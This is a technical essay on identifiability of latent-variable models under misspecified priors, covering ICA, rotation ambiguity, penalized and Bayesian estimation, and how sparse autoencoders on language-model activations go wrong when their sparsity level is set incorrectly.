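# When the assumptions that fix latent coordinates are false: misspecified priors and approximate identifiability

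## What has to be assumed before latent coordinates mean anything?

A latent-variable model explains an observation x by a list of hidden variables z, called latents, through the equation x = f(z), where f is called the mixing function. Psychologists have long used such models to trace test scores back to a few underlying abilities. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now apply them to activations. An activation is the vector of numbers, often thousands of entries long, that one layer of a language model computes for one token (a word or a fragment of a word). With x as the activation, the researchers hope that each coordinate of z will correspond to one thing the network represents at that point, such as "this text is in French" or "this noun is plural". In the simplest version f is a matrix A, so that x = Az, and each column of A is the direction in which one latent moves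 the activation.

A model can match the distribution of x perfectly and still have the wrong z, because models with quite different f and z can share one density. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, therefore separate generation from understanding. Producing realistic samples requires only the right density for x, while explaining them requires the right f and z.

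### Why a good fit leaves the coordinates open

The smallest example has two latents, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by an angle θ:

z₁′ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ
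z₂′ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Rotating the latents leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so z₁′ and z₂′ are again independent standard Gaussians. If Q is the rotation matrix, so that z′ = Qz, and we replace A with A′ = AQᵀ, then A′z′ = AQᵀQz = Az = x. The second model has the same prior on its latents as the first and reproduces every activation exactly.

The two models still describe the network differently. If a token has z = (1, 1), a rotation of 45 degrees changes its coordinates to (1.41, 0), so one analyst reports two active features and the other reports one. More data cannot show which model is right, because both predict the same data. Counting unknowns gives the same result. The matrix A has four entries, but a centred Gaussian in two dimensions is specified by only three numbers (two variances and a covariance), which leaves the rotation angle θ undetermined.

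Gauge freedom, a term from physics, is the set of coordinate changes that leave the fitted distribution of the data unchanged. In this example, the set contains every rotation and reflection. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) recounts how factor analysts have struggled with this freedom for decades as the problem of "factor rotation". A gauge-breaking prior is an assumption that picks out one of the equivalent coordinate systems.

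A model is identifiable if any two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂ that give the same distribution for x must be equal. In practice, researchers let the settings differ in harmless ways, such as the order of the latents or the units that measure them. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method. A better optimiser therefore cannot determine which rotation of the Gaussian latents is the right one.

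The Gaussian's unusual roundness explains the ambiguity when mixing is linear, but with nonlinear mixing the latents are ambiguous even if they aren't Gaussian. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if f may be any function, there are always infinitely many ways to write the data as a mixture of independent latents, and that these differ in non-trivial ways. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any set of two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. One such map stretches each latent separately until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the latents,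 then undoes the stretching. The new latents have the same joint distribution as the old ones, and a flexible f can compensate for the whole map.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with known true factors. Random seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They concluded that the learner needs an assumption and that the data must satisfy it. The assumption selects one solution, which is the true one only if the assumption holds for the data.

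### Three families of assumption

The oldest remedy is to keep f linear and assume that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components. Principal component analysis only removes correlations, which is too weak because, as the Gaussian example shows, every rotation of the round cloud is uncorrelated. If two independent latents are instead uniform between −1 and 1, their samples fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one reaches its extreme the other has to be zero. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state Comon's theorem for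 an invertible A with as many latents as observed dimensions. In this case, the data determine A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one latent is Gaussian. Independence therefore rules out every rotation that mixes non-Gaussian latents. The remaining ambiguities, according to Forré (2026) in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, are permutation, rescaling (including a flip of sign) and a shift of the zero point.

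That theorem does not cover the case that matters most for language models, where researchers usually look for many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Wang and Seigal show that A may still be recoverable in this case. For a typical A with one Gaussian latent allowed, ten observed dimensions are enough to fix the directions of 45 latents but not of 47. If no latent is Gaussian, it is enough that no two columns of A are parallel. Even when A is known, recovering the latents requires a further assumption, because A has more columns than rows and many different z give the same x.

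Sparsity supplies the further assumption. It holds that only a few latents differ from zero on any one input, as a paragraph on tax law involves few of the thousands of subjects that a language model can handle. In this setting A goes by the name of dictionary and the letter D. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns D together with an encoder that computes z from x, usually in a single layer. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, write its training objective in a form equivalent to

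L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λR(zᵢ) ], with zᵢ = encoder(xᵢ).

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the activation. The second is a penalty R, typically the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the latents), and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. A code of (2, 0) has a penalty of 2. Rotating it by 45 degrees, and adjusting D to compensate, gives (1.41, −1.41), which has the same reconstruction but a penalty of 2.83. When most codes lie on or near the axes, rotating them away from the axes raises the loss.

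This assumption also leaves the order of the coordinates undetermined. Halving z and doubling D lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so practitioners fix the length of D's columns to keep z from shrinking indefinitely. An encoder that outputs no negative numbers also determines the sign. Whether anything else stays undetermined depends on how sparse the codes are and how distinct the columns of D are.

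The penalty has a second reading, as a statement about probabilities. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give the derivation in full. Suppose that x = Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each dimension, and that before seeing any data the analyst gives each code the probability density p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z)). By Bayes' rule the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to p(x | z) p(z). Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

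−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + λR(z) + constant.

This is the bracket in the loss, apart from a rescaling of λ. Minimising the loss over z therefore finds the most probable code under that prior, and the penalty is the prior's negative logarithm.

On this reading, someone who adopts the loss because activations seem sparse also makes other assumptions. With the L1 norm, exp(−λR(z)) is a product with one factor per latent, each a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. This prior makes the latents independent and non-Gaussian, as in ICA. The loss also sums over tokens, and a sum of penalties is again a product of probabilities. Lubana and colleagues infer from this that an SAE treats the codes of successive tokens as independent draws from one distribution, and Mencattini and colleagues make the same argument for neighbouring patches of an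 image. The correspondence is imperfect because it holds D fixed and assumes that the encoder finds the best code, which a one-layer encoder often fails to do.

The third family allows f to be nonlinear and uses additional data. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) assume that the analyst observes an auxiliary variable u alongside x, such as a class label or the position in a time series. They also assume that the latents are independent given u: p(z | u) = Π p(zᵢ | u). The distribution of the latents changes with u while f stays the same, so a change of coordinates has to preserve the distribution for every value of u at once, which is much harder.

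The Gaussian pair illustrates the mechanism in the linear case. Suppose both latents have variance 1 when u = 0, and the first has variance 4 when u = 1 while the second stays at 1. When u = 0, the distribution is circularly symmetric, so rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. When u = 1, the rotated coordinates have a correlation of −0.6, so they are not independent given u, which rules out the rotation.

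The guarantee is looser for nonlinear models than for linear ICA. Under favorable conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues recover the latents up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, so an analyst may learn z³ when the true latent is z. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models only the square of a latent can be recovered, so its sign is lost. If u does little more than shift the means of the latents, the transformed latents can also remain linearly mixed. The theorems also require u to change the latents in sufficiently varied ways.

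### False assumptions, small samples and a score for recovery

Each of these results guarantees that the coordinates are right if the data arose in the assumed way. Misspecification means that no model in the assumed class generated the data, so the guarantee no longer applies. This is probably normal for language models. Lubana and colleagues found, for instance, that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation, which is hard to reconcile with a prior that treats tokens as independent.

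Having too little data is a different problem from having a false assumption, although the two can look alike on a single run. If the model is identifiable and its assumption is true, a sound estimation method converges to the true coordinates as the sample grows, typically with an error that halves each time the data quadruple. If the assumption is false, more data still make the estimate more stable, but the coordinates it settles on, which statisticians call pseudo-true, may be wrong. The remaining error then comes from the assumption, and collecting more activations will not shrink it.

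A model can also fit the data when one of its assumptions is false. Suppose the two true latents are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5. A model that assumes two independent Gaussian latents can still match the distribution of x exactly, given a suitable A.

To say how wrong the recovered coordinates are, researchers need a measure that forgives reordering and rescaling and nothing else. The usual one is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. For n true latents zᵢ and n recovered latents ẑⱼ,

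MCC = (1/n) max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|,

where π runs over all ways of pairing the true latents with the recovered ones. Suppose that two true latents have these correlations with two recovered ones:

| | ẑ₁ | ẑ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.20 | −0.95 |
| z₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing them in the order given yields (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15. Swapping yields (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90, so the MCC is 0.90. Taking the absolute value removes the minus sign, and correlation doesn't depend on scale.

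The MCC can be fairly high even when the recovered latents mix the true ones. If the only error is a rotation of two independent latents with equal variance, the MCC is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. A rotation of 10 degrees scores 0.98 and one of 30 degrees 0.87. At 45 degrees, where each recovered latent is an equal blend of both true ones, the score is still 0.71. Regressing the true latents on the recovered ones would give an R² of 1 in every case, because a rotation loses no information. R² tests recovery only up to a linear map, which is a much weaker standard. The MCC also depends on the correlation among the true latents, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with three latents in which changing that correlation alone changes the score. Computing the MCC against the true latents requires knowing z. Researchers know it for synthetic data, which they generate themselves,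 but not for the activations of a real language model, where they can only use the MCC to compare one learned set of latents with another.

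## What does a method recover when its assumption is false?

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) showed that when no parameter setting is correct, the estimate converges to the setting whose distribution is closest to the true one. White credits Berk and Huber with considering this case first.

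### The closest distribution in a false class

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g(x) is the true density of the data and f(x | β) is the model's density with parameters β, then

KL(g ‖ f) = E[log g(x)] − E[log f(x | β)],

where both averages run over the true distribution. The divergence is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives a short derivation of White's result. Maximum likelihood maximises the average of log f(xᵢ | β) over the sample, and by the law of large numbers this average approaches E[log f(x | β)]. The other term in the divergence does not contain β, so maximising the likelihood comes to the same thing as minimising the divergence.

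Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an analyst fits an exponential distribution with density r·exp(−rx). The maximum-likelihood estimate of r is one divided by the sample average, so it converges to 1. The fitted model then has the correct mean, but it assigns 13.5% probability to values above 2, where there are no data. White's theorem guarantees that the estimate converges to a limit, but we have to work out case by case whether a particular quantity is correct at that limit.

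Error bars don't measure how far the estimate's limit is from the truth. The exponential model's formula gives r a standard error of 1/√n for n observations, but the actual standard error is only 0.58/√n because the data are less spread out than the model assumes. The "sandwich" formula in the Stanford notes corrects this figure, but the corrected error bar still measures only how far the estimate is from its own limit.

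The theorem also requires that a single β minimise the divergence. Gauge freedom violates this condition because every rotation of Gaussian latents reaches the same minimum.

### The choice among equal fits

For a method that adds a penalty to its measure of fit, the objective has the form

L(Σ, θ) = D(Σ) + λR(Σ, θ).

Here Σ stands for everything that affects the distribution of the data (with Gaussian latents, the covariance matrix of x), and θ is the angle of rotation. D measures the misfit, and R is the penalty that expresses the assumption. Since D does not depend on θ, the best angle for any given Σ is the one that minimises R, whatever the value of λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.001 makes the penalty distort the fit less, but the penalty alone still determines the angle.

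Factor analysts often separate the two steps on purpose. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) describes the usual procedure, which first fits the loadings (the entries of A) by maximum likelihood and then searches the rotations for the one that minimises a criterion such as the sum of the loadings' absolute values. The sparsity here is in A, not in z. Suppose two independent Gaussian abilities produce four test scores. The first is a general ability that raises all four, and the second is a leaning towards words over numbers.

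| Test | True loadings | Loadings after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Reading | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Algebra | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Geometry | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The absolute values sum to 8 for the true loadings and to 5.66 after the rotation, so the criterion selects the rotated version. The analyst reports a verbal ability and a numerical one (with its sign flipped), although neither is a factor that produced the scores. As with any rotation of Gaussian latents, testing more people would not reveal the mistake. *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models* (2020) gives conditions under which minimising this sum recovers the true loadings. These conditions require sparse loadings, and here no true loading is zero.

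Bayesian analysis runs into the same difficulty. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, observed that a Bayesian can always analyse a model that is not identifiable, provided that the prior is a proper probability distribution. The price is that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. To see why, factor the prior into π(Σ)π(θ | Σ). The likelihood depends on Σ alone, so

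p(Σ, θ | data) ∝ [likelihood(Σ) π(Σ)] π(θ | Σ).

The data change only the part in square brackets. Given Σ, the posterior for θ is still π(θ | Σ). *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) shows that as the sample grows, the posterior for Σ shrinks to a point and the distribution of θ becomes the prior restricted to the coordinates that fit equally well. If an analyst who knows Σ is 90% sure that the true axes lie within 5 degrees of the network's own neurons, a million more activations will leave that figure at 90%. Data can still shift beliefs about θ indirectly, by revealing Σ, if the prior links θ and Σ.

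*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the example of an HIV survey of 787 people in which 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. If none of the 36 had HIV, the prevalence in the sample was 6.6%; if all of them did, it was 11.2%. Gustafson puts a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the infected share of the missing group, and the posterior is also uniform, whatever the data. A survey a thousand times larger with the same proportions would leave the same range. Assuming that results went missing at random gives a single estimate of 6.9%, but the choice of that value within the range comes entirely from the assumption.

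Economists face the same rotation problem when they use a structural vector autoregression to trace movements in prices, output and other series back to a few underlying shocks, because the model determines the shocks only up to a rotation. Lanne, Luoto and Rybarczyk (2026), in *Inference in Tightly Identified and Large-Scale Sign-Restricted SVARs*, put a uniform prior on the rotations. The likelihood is the same for every rotation, so the posterior over rotations is also uniform. Researchers then impose restrictions, for instance that a certain shock must raise one series and lower another, and discard the rotations that violate them. The data do not update the prior over the rotations that remain. *The Role of the Prior in Estimating VAR Models with Sign Restrictions* argues that worries about the uniform prior are greatly overstated in typical applications. Tight restrictions do limit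 the prior's influence, but the conclusions then depend more heavily on the restrictions being true.

The economists keep a set of rotations. An optimiser that minimises a penalty returns only one, and its output doesn't show how many others fit equally well.

### The same rule applied to Laplace and uniform latents

A false assumption can select the wrong axes even when the data contain enough information to find the right ones. Take two independent latents s₁ and s₂ with mean 0 and variance 1, mixed by an unknown invertible matrix. The first step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the observed coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, whitening reduces the unknown matrix to a rotation (possibly with a reflection). If the recovered axes make an angle θ with the true ones, the recovered coordinates are

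y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Suppose the analyst expects sparse latents and so chooses the θ that minimises the L1 penalty averaged over the data, J(θ) = E|y₁| + E|y₂|.

If the latents follow a Laplace distribution, each has a mean absolute value of 1/√2 = 0.707, so J = 1.414 on the true axes. At 45 degrees, y₁ is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which has a mean absolute value of 0.75, so J = 1.5. J is lower on the true axes, so the method finds them.

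Now let the latents be uniform between −√3 and √3, which also gives them variance 1. The mean absolute value of each is √3/2 = 0.866, so J = 1.732 on the true axes. At 45 degrees, s₁ + s₂ has a triangular distribution with a mean absolute value of 1.155. Dividing by √2 gives 0.816, so J = 1.633, and the rotated axes have the lower value. The formulas for the angles in between are

Laplace: J(θ) = √2 (1 + sin θ cos θ)/(sin θ + cos θ)
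uniform: J(θ) = √3 (cos θ + sin²θ/(3 cos θ)),

for θ from 0 to 45 degrees.

| Angle from the true axes | J, Laplace latents | J, uniform latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.414 | 1.732 |
| 15° | 1.443 | 1.713 |
| 30° | 1.484 | 1.667 |
| 45° | 1.500 | 1.633 |

The shape of the samples explains the reversal. Laplace samples stretch out along the true axes, where one coordinate is near zero, so their L1 penalty is low for their distance from the centre. Uniform samples fill a square, and its corners are farthest from the centre. On the true axes, a corner has coordinates (1.73, 1.73) and a penalty of 3.46. After a 45-degree rotation, the same corner is at (2.45, 0) and has a penalty of 2.45. Minimising the penalty therefore rotates the corners onto the axes.

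At 45 degrees, each recovered coordinate has a correlation of only 0.707 with either latent. For uniform latents, J falls steadily as the angle increases from 0 to 45 degrees. An optimiser that starts anywhere except exactly on the true axes therefore ends at 45 degrees, up to the order and sign of the coordinates, so all such runs agree on the same wrong answer.

The latents are independent and non-Gaussian throughout this example, so Comon's conditions hold and the distribution of the data determines the axes. The L1 rule fails because it also assumes that the latents' distributions have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Maximising the absolute value of excess kurtosis doesn't require that assumption, and it recovers the true axes for both Laplace and uniform latents. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's, and Forré lists it as 3 for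 the Laplace distribution and −1.2 for the uniform. Rotating two identically distributed latents by 45 degrees halves it, to 1.5 and −0.6, so its absolute value is larger on the true axes.

How wrong may the assumed density be before the L1 rule fails? Turning the axes by a small angle θ has two effects on E|y₁|. It shrinks the contribution of s₁ by a factor of cos θ, which lowers the average by E|s₁|θ²/2. It also mixes in a little of s₂, which raises the average by p(0)θ², where p(0) is the density of s₁ at zero. The same happens to E|y₂|, so if both latents have the same distribution

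J(θ) ≈ J(0) + [2p(0) − E|s|] θ².

When the bracket is positive, the true axes are a minimum.

| Latent distribution (variance 1) | 2p(0) | E\|s\| | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Logistic | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.143 |
| Gaussian | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.577 | 0.866 | −0.289 |

The logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. An analyst who assumes Laplace latents when they are logistic still gets the right axes. *Robust Independent Component Analysis via Minimum Divergence Estimation* (2012) derives the general condition for maximum-likelihood ICA with wrongly assumed densities: for every pair of latents, the sum of two terms of this kind has to be positive. The term is 0.707 for a Laplace latent and −0.289 for a uniform one, so a pair with one of each meets the condition, but a pair of uniform latents does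 not.

The true axes give the lowest J of any rotation when each latent is a Gaussian whose variance v is itself random. This broad class includes Laplace, logistic and Student's t variables. Given the variances, E|y₁| is proportional to √(v₁cos²θ + v₂sin²θ). The square root is concave, so this expression is at least cos²θ√v₁ + sin²θ√v₂. Adding the matching bound for y₂ gives a total of at least √v₁ + √v₂, which is the value on the true axes.

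Some estimators avoid choosing a density in advance. *Independent component analysis via nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation* (2012) studies one that assumes only that each latent's log-density is concave, which rules out multiple peaks and very heavy tails. When the latents violate this assumption, the fitted densities converge to the wrong shapes, but a non-Gaussian latent is never fitted with a Gaussian density, so the fit keeps the information that identifies the axes.

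### A prior on the angle and a prior on the latents

The L1 rule has two interpretations, which rest on different assumptions about the data. As a criterion for choosing among rotations, it requires no assumption about the data's distribution, because every rotation reproduces the covariance fitted in the first step. It can also be read as maximum likelihood for a model in which the latents are Laplace variables with variance 1. The average log-likelihood of that model is −√2 J(θ) − log 2, so minimising J maximises the likelihood and White's theorem applies directly.

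With uniform latents, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the Laplace model is 0.658 on the true axes and 0.518 at 45 degrees, so the model with the wrong coordinates is closer to the true distribution. White's theorem describes convergence to the closest distribution in the class, which need not have the coordinates closest to the true ones. Neither Laplace model fits well. Two independent Gaussians, which favour no rotation, have a lower divergence of 0.353.

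A Bayesian who adopts the Laplace model becomes more confident in the wrong angle as data accumulate, because the prior on the latents applies to every sample. Each sample adds an average of 0.14 to the log odds for 45 degrees against the true axes, and after 100 samples the odds are typically about 1.2 million to one. A prior on the angle itself enters only once, so its contribution to the log odds does not grow with more data.

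Gustafson makes the same distinction in general terms. If the true distribution of the data is possible under the false assumption, a large sample recovers that distribution, and the assumption determines whatever the data leave open, as with the four test scores. If the assumption excludes the true distribution, finding the limit requires White's theory. The Laplace model excludes the uniform data. It predicts that about 3% of the values of y₁ at 45 degrees will lie beyond ±2.45, but none do, so the data can reveal a false restriction of this kind.

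An analyst may not notice that a prior chosen to settle what the data cannot test also affects how well the model predicts the data. Nothing in the HIV survey can test whether results went missing at random, yet when Gustafson compared a model that assumes this with one that does not, the data favoured the model with the assumption by 3.73 to 1. Only 4.6% of results were missing. The prior without the assumption made very low missing rates improbable, while the prior with it made all rates equally likely. The model with the assumption therefore did better because it predicted the missing rate better, and the comparison gave no information about who in the missing group had HIV.

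### How far a small violation turns the axes

Uniform latents contradict the sparse assumption outright. When an assumption nearly holds, the error has a simple approximate form. Let J₀(θ) be the objective when the assumption is exactly true, with its minimum at the true angle, θ = 0. Suppose that a violation of size ε changes the objective to J₀(θ) + εJ₁(θ). At the new minimum, δ, the slope is zero:

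J₀′(δ) + εJ₁′(δ) = 0.

Since J₀′(0) = 0, for small δ the first term is about J₀″(0)δ, and the second is about εJ₁′(0). Solving for δ gives

δ ≈ −εJ₁′(0)/J₀″(0).

The error in the recovered angle is the slope that the violation adds to the objective at the true angle, divided by the objective's curvature there. The curvature measures how sharply the data and the assumption together single out the true angle. If the violation changes the objective equally on both sides of that angle, the slope is zero and the axes don't move, which is why replacing Laplace latents with logistic ones did no harm. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, obtain a ratio of this form for ICA when the mixing is slightly nonlinear and the penalty is smooth.

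As an illustration, suppose that 90% of activations come from two Laplace latents on the true axes. The other 10% come from Laplace latents on axes turned by 30 degrees, perhaps because the network uses somewhat different directions when it processes computer code. Both groups have the same covariance, so whitening works as before. The smaller group adds a slope of −0.120 per unit of ε at the true angle, and the curvature for Laplace latents is 1.414. With ε = 0.1 the rule gives

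δ ≈ 0.1 × 0.120/1.414 = 0.0085 radians,

or 0.49 degrees. Minimising the full objective numerically gives 0.57 degrees, so the approximation is a little low. Both are far below the 3 degrees that averaging the two sets of axes would suggest.

Sampling error also depends on the curvature. In the sandwich formula, the standard error of the angle is the standard deviation of the slope for one sample, divided by the product of √n and the curvature. For Laplace latents, this is about 0.71/√n radians. At roughly 5,000 samples it equals the 0.57-degree error caused by the violation, and with more samples the violation causes the larger error.

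If the latents in the larger group are logistic instead of Laplace, the curvature drops from 1.414 to 0.285, and the same rule predicts that the 10% minority turns the axes by 2.4 degrees. If they are Gaussian, the curvature is zero and the rule no longer applies. The objective is flat for 90% of the data, so the remaining 10% turn the recovered axes by the full 30 degrees.

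## What do sparse autoencoders return when activations are not sparse in the assumed way?

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing how many latents may be active at once. The usual measure is L0, the average number of active latents per token. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so k is its L0. A BatchTopK autoencoder makes the same selection over a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others and L0 can be a non-integer such as 1.8. With an L1 penalty, L0 depends on the penalty's weight λ.

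Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, because the network has a certain number of features active on an average token. Setting L0 below that number makes a false assumption about the data and changes the directions that the autoencoder learns. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as though any low L0 were acceptable and worse reconstruction were the only drawback of sparsity.

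### Too few active latents

Their smallest toy model has five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the true directions. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of f₀. Since training started from the correct solution, an incorrect one must have had a lower loss.

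The four latents acquired a negative component of f₀ when the correlation was −0.4, but no component of f₀ when there was no correlation. Negative mixing would be a nuisance in a language model, where most pairs of subjects rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry, which might contain a nonsensical negative amount of Harry Potter.

A larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again learned every feature, so the correlations alone did not prevent recovery. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. When the true dictionary was also limited to five active latents per input, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the learned dictionary. An analyst using a plot of error against L0 to choose between them would therefore discard the correct dictionary.

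The proof that training moves away from the truth considers an input on which features i and j are both active, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the budget leaves room only for latent i. The true dictionary misses feature j entirely, for an error of mⱼ². If we tilt the direction of latent i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε, the error becomes

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)²/(1 + ε²) ≈ mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ.

On inputs where the budget excludes no active feature, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε². With both strengths equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 when the budget excludes feature j, and rises from 0 to 0.01 when feature i is active alone. For small enough ε, the decrease always outweighs the increase. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss if some inputs have more active features than the budget allows.

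The proof assumes an autoencoder without biases (constants added in the encoder and decoder), and its predictions only partly match the experiments. It predicts that features mix if they sometimes occur together, and that the tilt is always towards the missing feature. In the toy model, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. The biases of the trained autoencoders probably explain the difference. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. Tilting latent i then helps only if the missing amount of feature j tends to be above or below its average when latent i fires, so the tilt has the same sign as the correlation.

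A tight limit on the number of active latents can also produce latents for combinations of features. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong*, f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 40%, both have strength 1, and only one latent can be active per input. The true dictionary has an average error of 0.4. Replacing the latent for f₂ with one that points along f₁ + f₂ reduces the error to zero, because every input then needs at most one latent. However, the latent for f₁ is then inactive whenever f₁ and f₂ occur together.

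Language-model autoencoders have a similar fault, which *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named feature absorption. The paper looked for latents that detect a word's first letter, a property with a known answer for every token. Latents that seemed to do this failed to fire on some of the words they should have covered. Sparsity favours this behaviour because if a latent for "snake" also contains the direction for "starts with S", the autoencoder can represent both features with one active latent instead of two. The results suggested that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to fix the problem.

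When L0 is too low, the latents reflect both the network and the assumed sparsity. They mix real features in proportions that depend on which features occur together in the training text. Retraining the autoencoder on different text could therefore change the latents even if the network stayed the same.

### Too many active latents, and how to find the right number

Setting L0 too high causes a milder failure. With an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature model, some latents became mixtures but many remained correct. An example with two features, f₁ and f₂, shows why mixtures appear. If the autoencoder can always use two latents, any two directions far enough apart in the plane of f₁ and f₂ can reconstruct every input. The true directions need only one latent when one feature is active, but using fewer latents doesn't lower the loss. The loss is therefore flat across these pairs of directions, much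 as it is for rotated Gaussian latents. When L0 is too low, by contrast, moving away from the true directions lowers the loss.

Training also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one autoencoder at an L0 of 20, lowered it gradually to the correct value of 11, and obtained the correct features. They started another at 2 and raised it to 11, but many of its latents were still wrong. They suspect that the mixtures learned when L0 is too low form a local minimum that training has trouble leaving.

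Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers looked for a symptom of mixing that requires no labels. If many latents contain a share of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The proposed metric is the average absolute cosine between the directions of two latents, taken over all pairs:

c_dec = average over i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|.

If the true features are perpendicular and two latents each contain f₀ with a weight of 0.3, the cosine between the latents is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap.

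Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small open language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 of about 200. They also checked this result with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a labelled property of the text. Performance across more than 100 probing tasks also peaked at an L0 near 200. Most open-source autoencoders for which they found figures have an L0 below 100.

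The agreement between the two curves is good evidence that an L0 well below 100 is too low for these models, but it doesn't show that the true number of active features is 200. The metric has broad minima, and the paper that introduced it recommends it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed worse, so one value may not suit every latent. The metric also relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular. If a network stores related concepts, such as the days of the week, in similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest c_dec may not be the true one.

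These failures can fairly be attributed to a badly chosen L0, since the toy autoencoders recovered correlated features exactly once L0 was right. Some architectures also reach the right L0 with little tuning. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds that threshold. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU autoencoders reached an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of penalty weights.

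However, the toy autoencoders that recovered everything had as many latents as there were features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 dropped to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained pieces of features that had no latent of their own. This is feature hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features to reconstruct part of the ones it leaves out.

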